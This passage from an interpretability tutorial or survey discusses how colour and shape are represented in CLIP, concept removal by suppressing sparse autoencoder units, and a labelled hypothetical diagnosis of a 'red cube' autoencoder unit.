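Using the difference between averages removed much more of the shortcut than the probe did, but it also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by eight points, which suggests that the penalty affected other useful features. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the evidence fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the difference between averages and to 0.55 with the probe, while accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed.

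*PEAK* (2026) removes concepts from a text-to-image model by suppressing units of a sparse autoencoder, and measures both whether the removed concept is gone and whether other concepts remain. After "Snoopy" was removed, a CLIP classifier recognised him in none of the pictures made from Snoopy prompts, and recognised other subjects in 94.84% of theirs. Removing Van Gogh's style left it recognisable in 13.67% of the pictures made from Van Gogh prompts and preserved 81.58% of the others. Measuring removal alone would favour a competing method, which left only 1% recognisable but preserved just 57.17% of the others.

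#### Results in CLIP

Abbasi and colleagues tested addition in CLIP by adding the text embedding of an adjective to the embedding of a picture, then searching for the nearest image. A search succeeded if the image it found had both the new attribute and the original object. The best model succeeded in 36% of cases, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 in 22%, and the two ResNet-50 models in about 9%. Adding an adjective's embedding therefore often fails to change the attribute while keeping the object, but the fault could lie in the text embedding rather than the image embedding. The colour-swapping experiment can't settle this, because both pictures showed the same shape, so the swap had little chance to change the shape.

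*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) tests most directly whether colour and shape are represented separately. It fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder to judge whether two objects have the same colour and shape, using 16 colours and 16 shapes. The fine-tuned encoder was right on at least 97% of new pictures. The study then took a picture whose objects differed only in colour and replaced the colour part of one object's representation so that the colours matched. The answer should change to "same" only if the replacement leaves the shape intact. Replacements of this kind succeeded in the early layers for both colour and shape, so the two occupy separate subspaces there.

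To find the subspaces, Lepori and colleagues used distributed alignment search, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The method keeps the network fixed and learns a rotation of its representation, so that swapping certain rotated coordinates has the effect that swapping the colour should have. The usual score is the share of new swaps that produce the expected answer (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025).

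Because training selects the rotation that makes swaps work, a high score could partly reflect the power of that search. Lepori and colleagues therefore inserted artificial colours. Sums of real colour vectors worked well in the early layers but random vectors did not, so not every vector in that subspace works. This result concerns image-patch vectors inside a fine-tuned encoder, and CLIP's final embedding could still mix the two properties.

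### Diagnosing a "red cube" unit

Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP embeddings of single objects in three colours and three shapes. The unit that best matches "red" responds only to red cubes, and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the reference direction. The numbers in this example are invented, but the order of the tests would suit a real case.

1. **Balance the data.** The autoencoder's training pictures contain far more red cubes than red spheres or cylinders. The researcher renders equal numbers of all nine combinations, retrains the autoencoder and recomputes the reference. The unit still responds only to red cubes, so this imbalance doesn't explain it.
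2. **Check the concept.** A program drew the pictures, so the labels are exact. The shades of red are the same for all three shapes, and several people call them all red.
3. **Look for the information.** A colour probe trained on spheres and cylinders identifies the colour of cubes 98% of the time, where guessing gives 33%. Colour is present, and the probe can read it from a shape it was not trained on.
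4. **Measure additive structure.** R² is 0.94, compared with an average of 0.50 after shuffling. The small remainder for the red cube is similar in both halves of the photographs, so the model has some conjunctive structure.
5. **Test the method without that structure.** The autoencoder returns a "red cube" unit for the additive copy too. With only six units, it returns one that responds to all red objects. The small conjunctive part is therefore not needed to produce the unit, and the larger dictionary's preference for combinations explains it.
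6. **Change the model's input to the comparison.** Replacing "red" with "blue" along the reference direction changes CLIP's preferred caption from "red cube" to "blue cube" in 96% of cases and from "red sphere" to "blue sphere" in 95%. Random steps of the same length do so in 2%. Removing the unit's own direction from a red cube weakens both "red" and "cube".

The researcher can conclude that CLIP has a colour direction that works across shapes and affects its choice of caption, and that the autoencoder merged this direction with shape. The diagnosis would have been reversed if R² had been 0.52, the remainder had recurred in new photographs, and the additive copy had produced a plain "red" unit. In that case, the "red cube" unit would describe the model better than the reference does.
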